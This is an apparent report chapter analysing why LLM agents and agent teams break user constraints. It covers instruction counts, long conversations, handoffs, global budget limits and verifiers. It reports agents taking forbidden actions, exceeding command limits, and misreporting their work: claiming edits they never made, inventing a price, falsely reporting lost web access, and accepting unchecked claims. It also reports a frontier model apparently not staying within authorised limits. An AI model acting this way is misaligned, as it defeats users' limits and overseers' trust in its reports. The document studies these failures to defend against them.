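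Constraints can also interfere with one another even when a model could satisfy them all. In a second test, Harada and colleagues gave models up to six style rules for Python code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept lines within 79 characters in 97% of cases when that was the only rule, and in 2% when it had all six. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 99% to 20%.

This may be because another rule required the program to include the MIT License notice, a standard legal text whose usual layout has a line of 78 characters. A Python comment starts with "#", normally followed by a space, which makes that line 80 characters long. A model that copies the notice in its usual layout would then break the length rule, even if it formats its own code correctly. It was possible to follow all six rules together, as GPT-4o did in 68% of cases.

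In agents' real prompts, violations depart from independence in the other direction, clustering in some instructions more than chance would predict. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2025) collected 707 instructions for *AGENTIF*, based on 50 real agent applications and averaging 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints. The model with the best average, OpenAI's o1-mini, kept 59.8% of the constraints and fully followed 26.9% of the instructions. If every instruction had 11.9 constraints and violations were independent, it would have fully followed only about 0.2%.

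Part of the gap arises because some instructions have far fewer constraints than others, and because Qi and colleagues left out conditional constraints that didn't apply. Violations probably also cluster. For example, an agent that answers in the wrong format can break several formatting rules at once. The average rate of compliance is therefore a poor guide to how many results are fully acceptable, and a benchmark should report both figures.

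Newer models can handle more constraints, but they too have a limit. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models to write short essays under 10 to 160 rules, which a program could check. Five of the rules were always the same and covered such things as the number of paragraphs and the exact closing sentence. The rest required or banned particular words. Each percentage below comes from 160 essays and gives the share that kept every rule:

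| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 73% | 45% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 59% | 35% | 9% | 1% |

Sonnet 5's result with 10 rules implies a success rate of about 99.4% per rule. At that rate, it would have kept all 40 rules in about 77% of essays, more than three times as often as it did. Most of the added rules were the easier kind, so the difficulty of the individual rules doesn't explain the drop. But fitting dozens of required words into a short essay may itself be hard, which would make the decline steeper than in a prompt whose rules concern different things. Eliav's paper has not been peer reviewed.

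Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, tried to remove such complications. Each rule told GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, to replace one word with another in a meaningless text. Every replacement was either right or wrong, and no rule affected another. The model could handle about 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly, but only about 18 or 19 at the highest density of words to replace. At least for this model, adding rules reduces accuracy even when the rules are trivial and don't compete.

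When a model has many instructions to follow, most of its errors seem to be omissions. Kutomanov's review of earlier work describes IFScale, a test in which 20 models had to include up to 500 given words in a business report. With 500 words, the best model included 68% of them, and the models' errors on long lists were mostly missing words. With 150 to 200 words, the models also missed those late in the list noticeably more often than early ones.

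### Long prompts and long conversations

An agent often reads a constraint long before it applies. A user may write "ask me before you send any email" at the start of a job, and the agent may first need to send an email 200 steps later. By then its conversation record contains search results, error messages and drafts, none of which mention the constraint.

In MMMT-IF, one of several conversational tests in Kutomanov's review, users add requirements about the form of the answers over up to 20 turns. Three models satisfied 81% of the requirements on average at the first turn and 64% at the twentieth. When the testers repeated all the requirements at the end of the input, compliance rose by an average of 22.3 percentage points. Much of the problem was therefore that the models missed requirements scattered through the conversation, even though they could meet them. Repeating the list is easy,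 but someone has to know which requirements are still in force.

SEQUOR, a 2026 benchmark that Kutomanov also describes, extends the conversation to 50 turns. Accuracy on a single constraint fell by more than 11% between the first turn and the last. It fell by more than 38% when there were several constraints from the start, and by more than 40% when users introduced them one after another. These figures depend on a judge model, which may be too lenient. In one of Harada and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o as a judge marked 66% of answers as following all ten instructions, while a program marked only 21%.

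Tests of recall from long documents measure a related but easier skill. Eliav asked five models for facts from a synthetic encyclopedia. All five answered almost perfectly when the text was up to about 64,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). At twice that length, Claude Haiku answered 38% of questions correctly when the encyclopedia was in plain text and 82% to 87% in three other formats. In these tests, the question indicates which fact to look for. An agent about to send a message has to recall the email rule without such a cue, so good recall in the test doesn't guarantee that the agent will apply a constraint at the right moment.

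Where a constraint is written also seems to matter. *MTAC-IFBench* (2026) tests coding agents over several turns and compares instructions in the user's messages with those in a repository policy file, a document of standing rules kept with the project's code. Compliance with the policy file declined much less over the turns than compliance with the user's messages. This may be because the program around the model keeps the file in view while the user's messages move further back in the conversation.

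In Eliav's experiment with single requests, the effect of where the rules were placed depended on the model. With 160 rules, moving the list from the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) to the user's message raised Claude Haiku's compliance by 6.6 percentage points and lowered Gemini Flash's by 8.7. Sonnet 5 showed no reliable difference. Developers would have to test placement with the model they use.

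### Habits and conflicting instructions

In the Wordle case, the model may have reproduced the usual solution because it had seen many word games with a fixed list. The number of constraints and the length of the prompt are less likely explanations, since the request was short and the ban was explicit.

Harada and colleagues tested a similar case, a style rule that required two spaces of indentation in Python, where programmers normally use four. When this was the only rule, GPT-4o always followed it, but smaller models from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families almost never did. The smaller models' failures look like habit, although a proper test would also ask for four spaces. If the models succeeded then, that would show they can follow an indentation rule but not one that departs from the usual number.

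Habit makes violations both likely and hard to spot. A program that breaks a constraint by using four-space indentation or a fixed word list still looks normal, so a reviewer with the same expectations may miss the violation.

Conflicting instructions cause a different kind of violation, because the agent can't satisfy all of them. Suppose a project's rules tell the agent to add a test for every change, and the user then writes "don't add any files". The agent might satisfy both by putting the test in an existing file. If no suitable file exists, it should ask or follow whichever instruction has priority. Qi and colleagues found that real agent prompts contain "meta constraints", which govern other constraints, and traced some of the models' errors to problems of priority.

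Agents can break a constraint that has been updated, even though the new version clearly overrides the old one. In *MTAC-IFBench*, they had more trouble with updated constraints than with newly added ones, probably because the old version remained in the conversation and interfered. An experiment by Wang and Sun that Kutomanov reviews supports this explanation. Models read a stream of updated values for several items and had to report the latest value of each. Llama 4 Maverick was almost perfect with two items but scored below 5% with 46, although the input was the same length.

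SEQUOR's results fit less well. Replacing a constraint mid-conversation restored compliance to its initial level, after which it fell faster than before. The two benchmarks use different tasks, though. To comply with a new rule, a coding agent may have to find and change files on disk that still follow the old one, whereas a model in a conversation only has to write its next answer differently.

Conditional constraints require a similar judgement about which rules apply now. An example from *AGENTIF* is "if the output exceeds 100 words, include the keyword paper". The agent has to notice that the condition is true and then act on it. No model that Qi and colleagues tested kept more than 41.5% of such constraints, whereas most of the stronger models kept between 55% and 60% of those stated without a condition. For constraints on tool use, the best model kept 45.7%.

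### When the constraint gets in the way of the task

A constraint may also compete with the task. As Harada and colleagues added rules in the test of coding style, the share of programs that worked stayed roughly stable, while the share that followed all the rules fell sharply. When models couldn't do everything, they tended to break the style rules first, perhaps because training for coding models often rewards programs that pass tests. Harada and colleagues didn't examine the cause.

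Adding a constraint can also make a model worse at its task. In a study by Mittal that Kutomanov describes, adding a requirement about the form of the answer reduced one model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 93% to 27%. The model's attempt to comply apparently disrupted its reasoning.

Coding agents show the same gap between solving a task and following its rules. *OctoBench* (2026) found that the gap was systematic when it tested eight models on 217 tasks. It used 7,098 checklist items, about 33 per task, and recorded the whole run as well as the final code. In *ANCHOR* (2026), which covers 358 tasks, violations were concentrated in the order of work, the use of tools and the agents' reports on what they had done. These are mostly process constraints, so tests of the finished code would miss many of them.

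Evidence from real projects is somewhat more favourable. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) used scripts to check whether agents' commits (saved changes to a project's code) followed explicit instructions in the project's context files. Compliance was common but varied between kinds of instruction and between agents. The scripts can only check instructions whose effects are visible in a commit, which excludes many process constraints.

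None of these results shows that an agent broke a rule because the rule kept it from reaching its goal. Suppose an agent has to repair a program without changing the configuration file, and the fault turns out to be in that file. The agent should stop and tell the user. If it edits the file instead, it may have forgotten the rule or treated the repair as more important, and the violation count would be the same either way.

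An experiment could test whether an agent forgets the rule or puts the goal ahead of it by using the same prompt with two versions of the program. In the first, the fault is in an ordinary file, so the agent can succeed without breaking the rule. In the second, the fault is in the configuration file, which the rule forbids the agent to edit. A forgetful agent would sometimes edit the configuration file in the first version too, while an agent that puts the goal first would do so mainly in the second. The experiment could also repeat the rule just before the edit, which should help a forgetful agent much more. A forgetful agent may need only a reminder, which is easy to add, but an agent that will break a rule it has just read needs a restriction it can't override, such as file permissions that block the edit.

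### Whether stronger models solve the problem

Stronger models do follow more constraints, and reasoning before answering helps. Harada and colleagues compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before the final answer. The table shows how often some of them followed every instruction:

| Model | Ten writing instructions | Six coding-style rules |
|---|---|---|
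| GPT-4o | 21% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 38% | 12% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 53% | 18% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 78% | 37% |

DeepSeek-R1 goes through the instructions one by one in its reasoning before writing the text, which probably helps it avoid omissions. But o3-mini, by far the best at the writing tasks, did much worse than GPT-4o on the coding rules. So a model's score on one set of constraints is a weak guide to its score on another.

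A model's reasoning can itself lead to violations. In Eliav's test, Gemini Flash did badly when given 40 or more rules as prose or in a table. Many of the failed answers contained no essay, only the end of what appeared to be the model's internal check of the rules.

By 2026, constraint-following had improved but was still far from reliable. Claude Sonnet 5 followed all of Eliav's rules in 94% of essays when given 10 rules, but in none when given 80. *ANCHOR* tested 19 combinations of model and surrounding software. The best, Claude Opus 4.8 in the coding tool Cline, satisfied 70.1% of the individual constraints and passed every checklist item in 19.0% of tasks. Five engineers reviewed the constraints from 50 tasks and judged 94% of them feasible, so impossible demands can explain only a small part of the shortfall.

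OpenAI's experience with GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that the problem persists in frontier models too. Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release the model in October, and that in internal tests Astra had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). Without a published violation rate, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether Astra was worse than its predecessors or OpenAI was applying a stricter standard. It is also unclear whether the model misjudged the limits, lost track of them or crossed them to finish a task.

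A model can also become less likely to break a constraint at each step and still break constraints in more of its runs, because stronger models take on longer jobs. An agent that breaks a constraint in one action out of 500 will do so at least once in about 10% of runs with 50 actions. A better agent that does so in only one action out of 1,000, but takes 1,000 actions per run, will break a constraint at least once in about 63% of runs.

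## How a constraint is lost between agents

In a team, many agents never see the user's request. They work from a message that another agent wrote, and a constraint missing from that message can't affect what they do.

In a hypothetical example, a user asks for a weekend trip to Lisbon that costs no more than 1,000 euros in total and allows free cancellation of every booking. An orchestrator divides the job among a flight agent, a hotel agent and an activity agent.

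### Where the cancellation rule can disappear

The orchestrator may drop the rule when it rephrases the request. "Find a central hotel for two nights at a good price" is a clear subtask, and a hotel agent that books a cheap non-refundable room has carried it out.

*AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on which language models build AI agents, reports a case from the AppSciAgent system. Its orchestrator had the name of the field in which uploaded files would arrive, `file_data`, but didn't pass it to the coding agent. The coding agent wrote a program that looked in `content`, `data` and `b64` instead, so the program never read the contract it was supposed to review. The orchestrator's instructions told it to include relevant context, but evidently this wasn't specific enough. Such losses affected 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), mainly in compliance review, where the affected builds scored 0.18 on average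 and the others 0.44.

The field name can also be wrong because the orchestrator never learned the right one, or because the coding agent received it and still made a mistake. The finished program looks the same in all these cases, so telling them apart requires reading the messages between the agents.

The rule may also reach the hotel agent in a weaker form. If the orchestrator writes "free cancellation preferred", the instruction still covers cancellation, but the agent may now give up free cancellation for a lower price.

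An agent's role prompt can override even a correctly copied constraint. Suppose the developer's standing instruction to the hotel agent is "always book the cheapest suitable room". This conflicts with the user's cancellation rule, because non-refundable rooms usually cost less. A single agent would at least have the rule in the user's own message, but the hotel agent receives it only as a line in another agent's message and may well follow its standing instruction instead.

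Finally, the rule may be ambiguous. A hotel might offer free cancellation until a week before arrival, and only the user can say whether that is enough. The hotel agent can often reach the user only through the orchestrator, which takes longer than guessing.

Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, a preprint from the company Tote AI, gives an exact condition for when an agent can do without the missing information. Let C(x) be the set of valid actions in situation x, and let Ω(x) be what the agent sees in that situation. An agent that sees y can be sure of acting validly only if

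⋂ C(x) ≠ ∅, taken over all situations x with Ω(x) = y

The agent can be sure of choosing a valid action only if all the situations that look the same to it share at least one. If there are k such situations and no action is valid in more than one of them, the best strategy succeeds with probability 1/k. The hotel agent therefore needs to ask what the rule means only when no room offers free cancellation up to the day of arrival, because such a room would satisfy every reading of the rule.

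Heng gave GPT-6 Sol 40 logs of changes to a shared setting and asked it to name the version now in force. The last entry in each log was hidden, which left three possible answers. The model got 12 to 17 right, depending on its reasoning effort, while guessing would get about 13. A planner working with a verifier got 13 right, so discussing the problem didn't help either. With a tool that could read the hidden entry, the model got all 40 right.

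In a companion study that Heng describes, Claude Haiku 5.5 named the version from before the hidden entry in 76 of 80 tasks, as if nothing had happened since. If workers fill gaps with the same default assumption, several copies of a worker will tend to make the same wrong guess.

### How much survives a handoff

In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined what happens after an agent has noticed a constraint. They invented office tasks in which a policy forbade an action until a condition was met, such as someone's approval. A reviewer read the full policy and correctly identified the restriction. A second model call wrote the handoff to an executor, which chose an action without seeing the full policy.

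In one task, the reviewer found that nobody had approved sending a summary to an outside vendor. The handoff writer called the approval a formality that shouldn't block the deadline. The executor acknowledged that the approval was missing and sent the summary anyway. A search of the handoff for "approval" would have found the word, even though the writer did not treat approval as a requirement.

The main experiment had 1,296 runs with six model set-ups. These are some of the results:

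| How the handoff treated the constraint | Constraint weakened or missing | Executor chose the forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Passed it on directly | 0% | 0% |
| Compressed it but kept fixed fields | 27.8% | 0% |
| Fitted it into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeated that the risk was low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Left the approval to a later agent | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Compressed it several times | 97.2% | 31.9% |

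Repeated compression damaged more handoffs than leaving the approval to a later agent, but led to about half as many forbidden actions. One possible reason is that the executor is cautious when a summary is vague, but more likely to go ahead when told that someone will handle the approval later.

These percentages aren't estimates of how often ordinary handoffs fail, because Sun and colleagues chose conditions that put pressure on the constraint and set up the executor to proceed if it saw only a caveat. The results also varied widely by model. Across all conditions, Qwen3.5-397B weakened or lost the constraint in 16.2% of runs, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro without extended reasoning did so in 70.4%.

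An agent working alone can lose constraints in much the same way. When its conversation record approaches the model's length limit, the surrounding software has the model summarize the record and keeps only the summary, a step called compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied this on ProgramBench, where agents rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth.

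About a third of the rules survived ten summaries. Fewer than 2% would have survived if every summary had dropped a third of the remaining rules, so a rule seems most likely to be lost in the first summary. The evidence is limited because Salle and colleagues used only two programs and relied on Claude Sonnet 5 to judge which rules were missing. Runs with ten summaries may also differ from shorter runs in other ways.

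In recorded sessions with real users, Salle and colleagues also found that compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Most of these instructions are process constraints. An agent can reread its files to see what it is building, but an instruction like "don't touch this folder" may exist only in the conversation. In the ProgramBench runs, the scores hardly changed when compaction came earlier, so a developer who watched only the scores would have no reason to look for lost rules.

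Agents discover some constraints while they work, rather than finding them in the request. The flight agent might learn that an airline refunds a ticket only if the customer phones within a day. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured how well such discoveries pass from one agent to the next. Language models played 56 small text games with hidden rules. Either one agent played eight rounds and kept its whole history, or eight agents played one round each and passed on a note of at most 300 characters.

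All six models learned less in the chain, which lost between 19% and 48% of what the single agent gained from its history. Most of this loss came from writing summaries of summaries, not from the 300-character limit on notes. Each game had a reference note that stated all its rules within that limit. When each new agent received the complete record of earlier rounds, the chain did as well as the single agent. When the writer could read the complete record but the next player still got only 300 characters, the chain recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the games with the largest losses. A rule that takes several rounds to recognise can't get into a note if each writer has seen only one round and the previous note.

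### The 1,000-euro limit

The trip can still go wrong even if every handoff is accurate. Suppose the orchestrator asks each agent for a reasonable price. The flight agent reports 450 euros, the hotel agent 400 and the activity agent 250. Each agent has followed its instructions, but the total is 1,100 euros.

Copying the limit into every subtask wouldn't prevent this, since all three prices are below 1,000. The user's constraint is

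flight + hotel + activities ≤ 1,000

and no agent can tell whether it holds from its own price. It is a global constraint, which applies to the combined result and to no single part. Unless someone adds up the prices and can refuse a booking, nobody in the team is responsible for it.

Heng observed the same failure in a team with a planner, an executor and a verifier, which was allowed to run at most 20 commands in total. The team exceeded the limit in all five runs, using about three times its allowance. When the agents were shown the current count, they still exceeded the limit in four of five runs. When the surrounding program kept the count and blocked the 21st command, the team stayed within the limit every time.

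That last result follows almost by definition, because a team can't run a command that the program refuses. Average progress on the task didn't fall, which is more interesting, although five runs are too few to rule out a moderate drop. Having a verifier on the team made no difference to the overuse of commands. The verifier had been told to check the result, which doesn't show how many commands were run.

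Global constraints don't have to involve a sum. *MAC-Bench* (2026), which tests teams on interconnected tasks, includes the constraint that no employee's shifts may overlap. A system called Superagent delegated the work and produced a plan with conflicts over shared resources. In another case, separate workers under a shared coordinator prepared records for sixteen sessions that satisfied the common schedule, so dividing the work doesn't always cause such conflicts.

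### What a taxonomy of communication failures finds

It would be useful to know how often requirements get lost in teams that nobody has put under experimental pressure. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, might seem to offer that figure. They collected 7,300 runs in which agents debated a question over several rounds. The tasks included medicine, finance, ethics and programming. From these they took the 3,211 runs that had more than one round and ended in a wrong answer, and sorted the errors into six categories:

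| Category | Share of failed runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery and correction | 94.9% | Agents keep a wrong interpretation after a correction |
| Consensus and decision | 83.4% | Agents agree before anyone has checked the answer |
| Coordination | 53.0% | A moderator selects the wrong answer |
| Tools and evidence | 44.5% | An agent ignores a search result or keeps it to itself |
| Reasoning and understanding | 43.3% | An agent misreads the question |
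| Communication | 14.2% | Agents work from different interpretations |

A run can fall into several categories. The figure for recovery failures is high partly because every run in the collection ended in failure. Recovery failures also appeared in 37% of 500 successful debates, compared with 94% of the failures.

Lost requirements hardly appear in the 3,211 runs. Only 29 runs (0.9%) have the label "poor information sharing", which applies when one agent has information and doesn't communicate it clearly. This doesn't show that handoffs are safe, because the agents in these debates mostly worked on the same question, so no orchestrator had to restate it and risk leaving something out. Pitre and colleagues list software teams and long tasks among the settings that their collection doesn't fully cover.

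A label for problems with roles and access comes closer to capturing this kind of loss. It applies to 393 runs (12.2%) and covers cases where the division of labour left an agent without information, but also other kinds of poor coordination. In another 351 runs (10.9%), an agent misread the question and may have misread a constraint, but it had the question in view.

Pitre and colleagues also tried to predict errors one round before they began. Their statistical model caught 69% of the cases in which agents agreed too early, and 60% of its warnings for that error were correct. For failure to resolve a disagreement, it caught 70% of cases, and 52% of its warnings were correct. It did best on failure to recover after an agent had given no answer, where it caught 74% of cases and 88% of its warnings were correct. These results are useful, but they don't support the claim of "very high recall"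 in the paper's introduction. A simple rule that warns whenever the agents disagree caught 97% of the early agreements, but only 45% of its warnings were correct, about the same as if it had warned in every debate.

The method can't detect a lost constraint because it uses the agents' answers, how these change and the agents' stated confidence, but not the text of their messages. To detect a missing requirement, a monitor would have to compare each handoff with the original request.

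### Whether dividing the work is the cause

The fairest test gives one agent and a team the same model, task and budget. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) does this for questions that require combining several facts. With the same number of reasoning tokens, a single agent matched or beat the teams in all three model families tested.

The paper explains this with the data processing inequality from information theory. If an orchestrator turns a request X into a message M, and a worker produces a result Y from M alone, then

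I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; M)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The worker can't recover anything about the request that the orchestrator left out. This is an upper limit, though, and it doesn't mean that every handoff loses something important. A message that contains every relevant constraint loses nothing that matters. The experiment also measured correct answers, which are only indirect evidence about constraints.

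Heng provides a more direct comparison. Agents had to match terms across several vocabularies without treating two terms from the same vocabulary as one. Suppose one agent matches term A1 with B, another matches B with C, and a third matches C with A2. Each match can look sensible, but together they equate A1 and A2, which come from the same vocabulary. None of the 40 results had such a conflict when one view contained everything, but 9 of 40 did when the agents had separate views. Here, dividing the information does seem to have caused the violations.

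In other comparisons, teams do no worse than a single agent. Heng reanalysed 164 matched cases from TeamBench, a benchmark for agent teams, and found no significant difference between a team and a single agent with all the information. Kahn (2025) reported in Fortune that one team design performed 80% better than a single agent in tests by Google researchers. Another team, whose agents worked in parallel on narrow roles without a coordinator, performed 57% better. Higher performance doesn't show that the teams kept every constraint, but it is a good reason not to abandon teams.

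Access to information seems to matter more than the number of agents. In the debates of Pitre and colleagues, letting agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate on two sets of multi-step questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. Going from three agents to seven made no significant difference, and neither did assigning explicit roles. In Liu's experiment, too, changing the agent did no harm as long as the new one got the full record. Dividing work is harmful mainly when it forces agents to work from shortened or partial information, but developers often divide work because the full record is too long for one agent.

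### Passing on the original request

The simplest remedy is to give every agent the user's request word for word, next to its own subtask. The hotel agent would then see the cancellation rule even if the orchestrator left it out. In the 336 runs where Sun and colleagues' handoff passed the constraint on directly, no executor chose a forbidden action. That is encouraging, but each handoff concerned one clearly stated restriction, which is easier to follow than a long request.

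*RECAP* (2026), a method for training agents on long tasks, applies the same idea to compaction. The software keeps the original task prompt and adds the summary after it, so a rule in that prompt can't be lost. A rule that the user adds later would survive only if the summary included it, but the software explicitly instructs the summarizer to include constraints.

Passing a request to every worker takes much less context than passing a full record. The agent prompts that Qi and colleagues collected average roughly 2,300 tokens. If ten workers each call the model 30 times, repeating a text of that length in every call adds about 690,000 input tokens in total, but only 2,300 to each call. A full record of a single long run can reach several hundred thousand tokens, which would fill much or all of each worker's context window.

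A longer list of constraints also makes each one harder to follow, as Harada and colleagues showed in tests. An activity agent gains little from reading rules about luggage. The orchestrator could mark the constraints that apply to each subtask and still include the rest, so that a mistake in marking doesn't remove a rule.

Heng studied how little information an agent needs. In a simulation, a program began with a small set of fields and added another whenever it could not tell a valid action from an invalid one. It ended with an average of 3.5 out of about 12 fields, used 28% of the resources needed to share them all, and accepted no invalid actions. However, the simulation's rules made it possible to identify every invalid action, which a user's request in ordinary language rarely does.

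### Handoffs with fixed fields

A structured handoff has fixed fields that the writer must fill in. Sun and colleagues used four: whether the agent must stop, which condition is still open, who can resolve it, and what the agent may do in the meantime. For the hotel booking, the fields might read "do not book", "free cancellation not confirmed", "the user can waive this" and "hold the room without payment".

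They inserted all four fields into 64 damaged handoffs and gave the repaired handoffs to two executors. The executors recognised the constraint in 99.2% of cases, up from 6.2%, and the rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. The repair also replaced the recommended action with a permitted one, which may explain part of this effect.

In a related test, executors chose the forbidden action in 81.2% of cases without any repair. Adding only the open condition reduced this to 73.4%, while adding only the instruction to stop reduced it to zero. An executor that knows the approval is missing may still go ahead unless the handoff includes an instruction not to.

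A prescribed ledger of confirmed, rejected and open points barely improved Liu's chains. This is compatible with Sun's finding, because the reviewer in Sun's tasks had already identified the constraint, and fixed fields kept it from getting lost. Liu's agents often hadn't worked out the rule yet, so they had nothing to put in the field. When a discovery is unfinished, it is better to write each new summary from the full record.

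Checks by the receiving agent can also prevent violations. When Sun and colleagues told the executors to check for visible authorisation before acting, forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%. The handoffs were not repaired, and the constraint was still damaged in 95.3% of them, so another agent that read the same handoff without that instruction could still take a forbidden action.

### An owner for each global constraint

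To enforce the 1,000-euro limit, some part of the system must be responsible for it, see all the prices and be able to refuse a booking. Passing on the full request or using a better form isn't enough. An orchestrator that receives only summaries can't enforce the limit reliably, but a program can if the constraint is as simple as a sum.

One option is to divide the limit beforehand. If the flight agent may spend 400 euros, the hotel agent 350 and the activity agent 250, the total can't exceed 1,000 euros as long as each stays within its share. *Agent Contracts* (2026) extends this to a hierarchy in which an orchestrator splits its allowance into smaller contracts for its workers. Heng tested both divided allowances and a central count, and the team kept to its limit in all five runs either way.

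Fixed shares can rule out good solutions. A flight for 450 euros, a room for 300 and activities for 250 would fit the user's limit exactly, but the flight agent would have to reject the flight because it exceeds its share. A central count avoids this but favors whichever agent books first. In the original example, the flight and the hotel would both be approved, leaving 150 euros for activities that cost 250. The owner should therefore collect all the offers before anyone pays, check the total, which here is 1,100 euros, and ask for cheaper ones.

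This takes an extra round of messages and makes the agents wait for one another, which loses some of the speed of working in parallel. The repair can also reduce the quality of the result. In Heng's vocabulary tasks, a check across the whole set of matches removed all nine conflicts but made the matches less accurate on average.

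## Why a verifier accepts a wrong result

When an agent has broken a constraint or never received it, a verifier can still keep the result from reaching the user. This works only if the verifier receives the right question and the evidence, it judges the evidence correctly, and the system acts on its verdict. A check can fail at any of these points, and a better model helps with only some of them.

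### Checks that are easier than the task

Cemri and colleagues found that many verifiers made only superficial checks, such as whether the code compiles or whether any TODO comments remain, despite being prompted to verify thoroughly. Both checks rely on proxies, which are properties that are easy to test and usually accompany correct work. A chess program can compile and still break the rules of chess. Searching for "TODO" can also miss unfinished work, as it would in the chess program that had rules only for pawns, where the comment marking the gap was "Add more piece logic here".

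Running a program can also be a proxy for checking the result. In one AG2 run in the MAST collection, the problem describes a shopper who buys an aquarium, rocks, coral, fish food and 20 fish, but it gives no price for the fish. The agent entered 20 dollars for them, and its program ran without an error and printed a total of 43. The run confirmed the addition but couldn't reveal that the agent had made up the price of the fish.

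Changing what a verifier checks can improve results even if the model stays the same. When Cemri and colleagues added a step that checked ChatDev's programs against the overall goal of the task, ChatDev succeeded on five more of the 32 tasks, an increase of 15.6 percentage points.

Benchmarks use proxies as well. Tests of customer-service agents often compare the database at the end of a run with the expected one, which can't show whether the agent followed the company's procedures on the way. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, counted a run as successful only if the procedure was sound too:

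| Model | Retail, end state only | Retail, procedure too | Airline, end state only | Airline, procedure too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2 | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

More than three quarters of Mistral's apparent successes turned out to be invalid. The broken rules were mostly process constraints. A language model judged much of the procedure, but a manual review of 131 such cases confirmed 92% to 95% of its findings.

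### What the verifier can see

A verifier can't enforce a constraint it hasn't been given. If the verifier of the Lisbon trip receives only a subtask that omits the cancellation rule, it will approve a non-refundable room, and the approval will be correct under its instructions. A verifier also needs access to whatever the constraint applies to. The message "booked with free cancellation" doesn't show that the booking exists or what its terms are.

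Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, measured how much a judge's verdicts depend on what it can see. In a simulated support desk, a program inserted one fault into runs that were otherwise correct, so the right verdict on each of the 400 runs was known. The judge, a mid-sized language model, saw only the customer's request and the final reply. Four kinds of fault left the reply unchanged, yet the judge still flagged between 34% and 76% of those runs, depending on the fault.

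That looks like partial success, but the judge had detected nothing. Its input was identical to the input from the clean run, so it flagged the clean runs just as often. Mohammadi therefore proposes a score called paired discrimination:

flag rate on faulty runs − flag rate on the same runs without the fault

The score is zero for these four kinds of fault. The judge flagged 84% of the faults that changed the outcome of the run, but its paired score was only 0.393 because it also flagged about 45% of the clean versions. A developer who tests a verifier only on faulty work will miss these false alarms and overrate it.

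When the judge saw every step but was still asked only about the reply, its score on the four hidden kinds of fault rose from zero to 0.69. When it was told to check each step, the score reached 1.00. A perfect score is unlikely outside a simulation this simple, with one planted fault per run. The difference between 0.69 and 1.00 is more useful because it comes entirely from the wording of the question.

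More evidence helps a verifier only while the evidence remains legible. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares the verdicts of language models with those of human annotators on 931 runs in which agents operated smartphone apps. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, a method that used only the last screen was right in 76.4% of cases, and a simpler method that used 16 screenshots from the whole run was right in 91.2%. Accuracy fell to 86.6% with 192 screenshots, which were shrunk to keep the total cost about the same. The last-screen and 16-screenshot methods also used different prompts, so not all of the improvement between them comes from the additional screenshots.

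### Reports in place of evidence

In a team, the agent that decides whether work is finished often sees only another agent's description of it. This led to an error in a HyperAgent run in the MAST collection, where the task was to fix a bug in matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. According to Cemri and colleagues, the agent that executes code described its output as "just an example". The planner thanked it for running the test and treated the tests as passed.

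The planner received a message in place of test results. It could not have continued if the system had required the log of an actual test. Cemri and colleagues labelled this run as breaking a role and withholding information, but not as incorrect verification (FM-3.3). Their count of FM-3.3 therefore misses at least one case in which an agent accepted work on false grounds.

In another HyperAgent run, the editing agent reported a change to Flask, a web framework, that it had not made. Comparing the file before and after the supposed edit would have revealed this immediately.

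*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, published in October 2026, provides much broader evidence with recent models. It covers more than 2,500 runs in 488 scenarios, including legal work, customer records, security incidents and contract negotiations. The agents were Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, running models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent acted for a different person or organisation, whose interests might agree or conflict with the others'. Each ran in its own isolated container with private documents, tools and credentials, and could reach the others only by sending messages. The researchers could compare an agent's claims with the log of its actions.

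No run was found in which an agent fetched a source again or repeated a query to test another agent's factual claim, though some agents did redo calculations. In one research task, a coordinator received quotations from news sites and submitted its answer with the remark "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions", without opening any of the sites. The quotations were genuine and the answer was correct, but the coordinator would have accepted invented quotations too.

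False reports of failure spread too. One agent had access to the web but reported that it had none, because its built-in browsing tool was blocked and it didn't try the command line. Teammates who believe such a report stop trying as well.

Verification took place only where the set-up forced it, for example when a program compared two sets of numbers and returned "FAIL". The researchers found no spontaneous rechecking in such a large collection, which is good reason not to count on it. Their labelling was partly automated and may have missed a few rechecks, and they make no claim about how often each failure occurs. No agent had been appointed as a verifier, so these results don't show that agents verify badly when that is their job. Many claims also couldn't be checked independently because the relevant documents were private.

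### Confident claims of success

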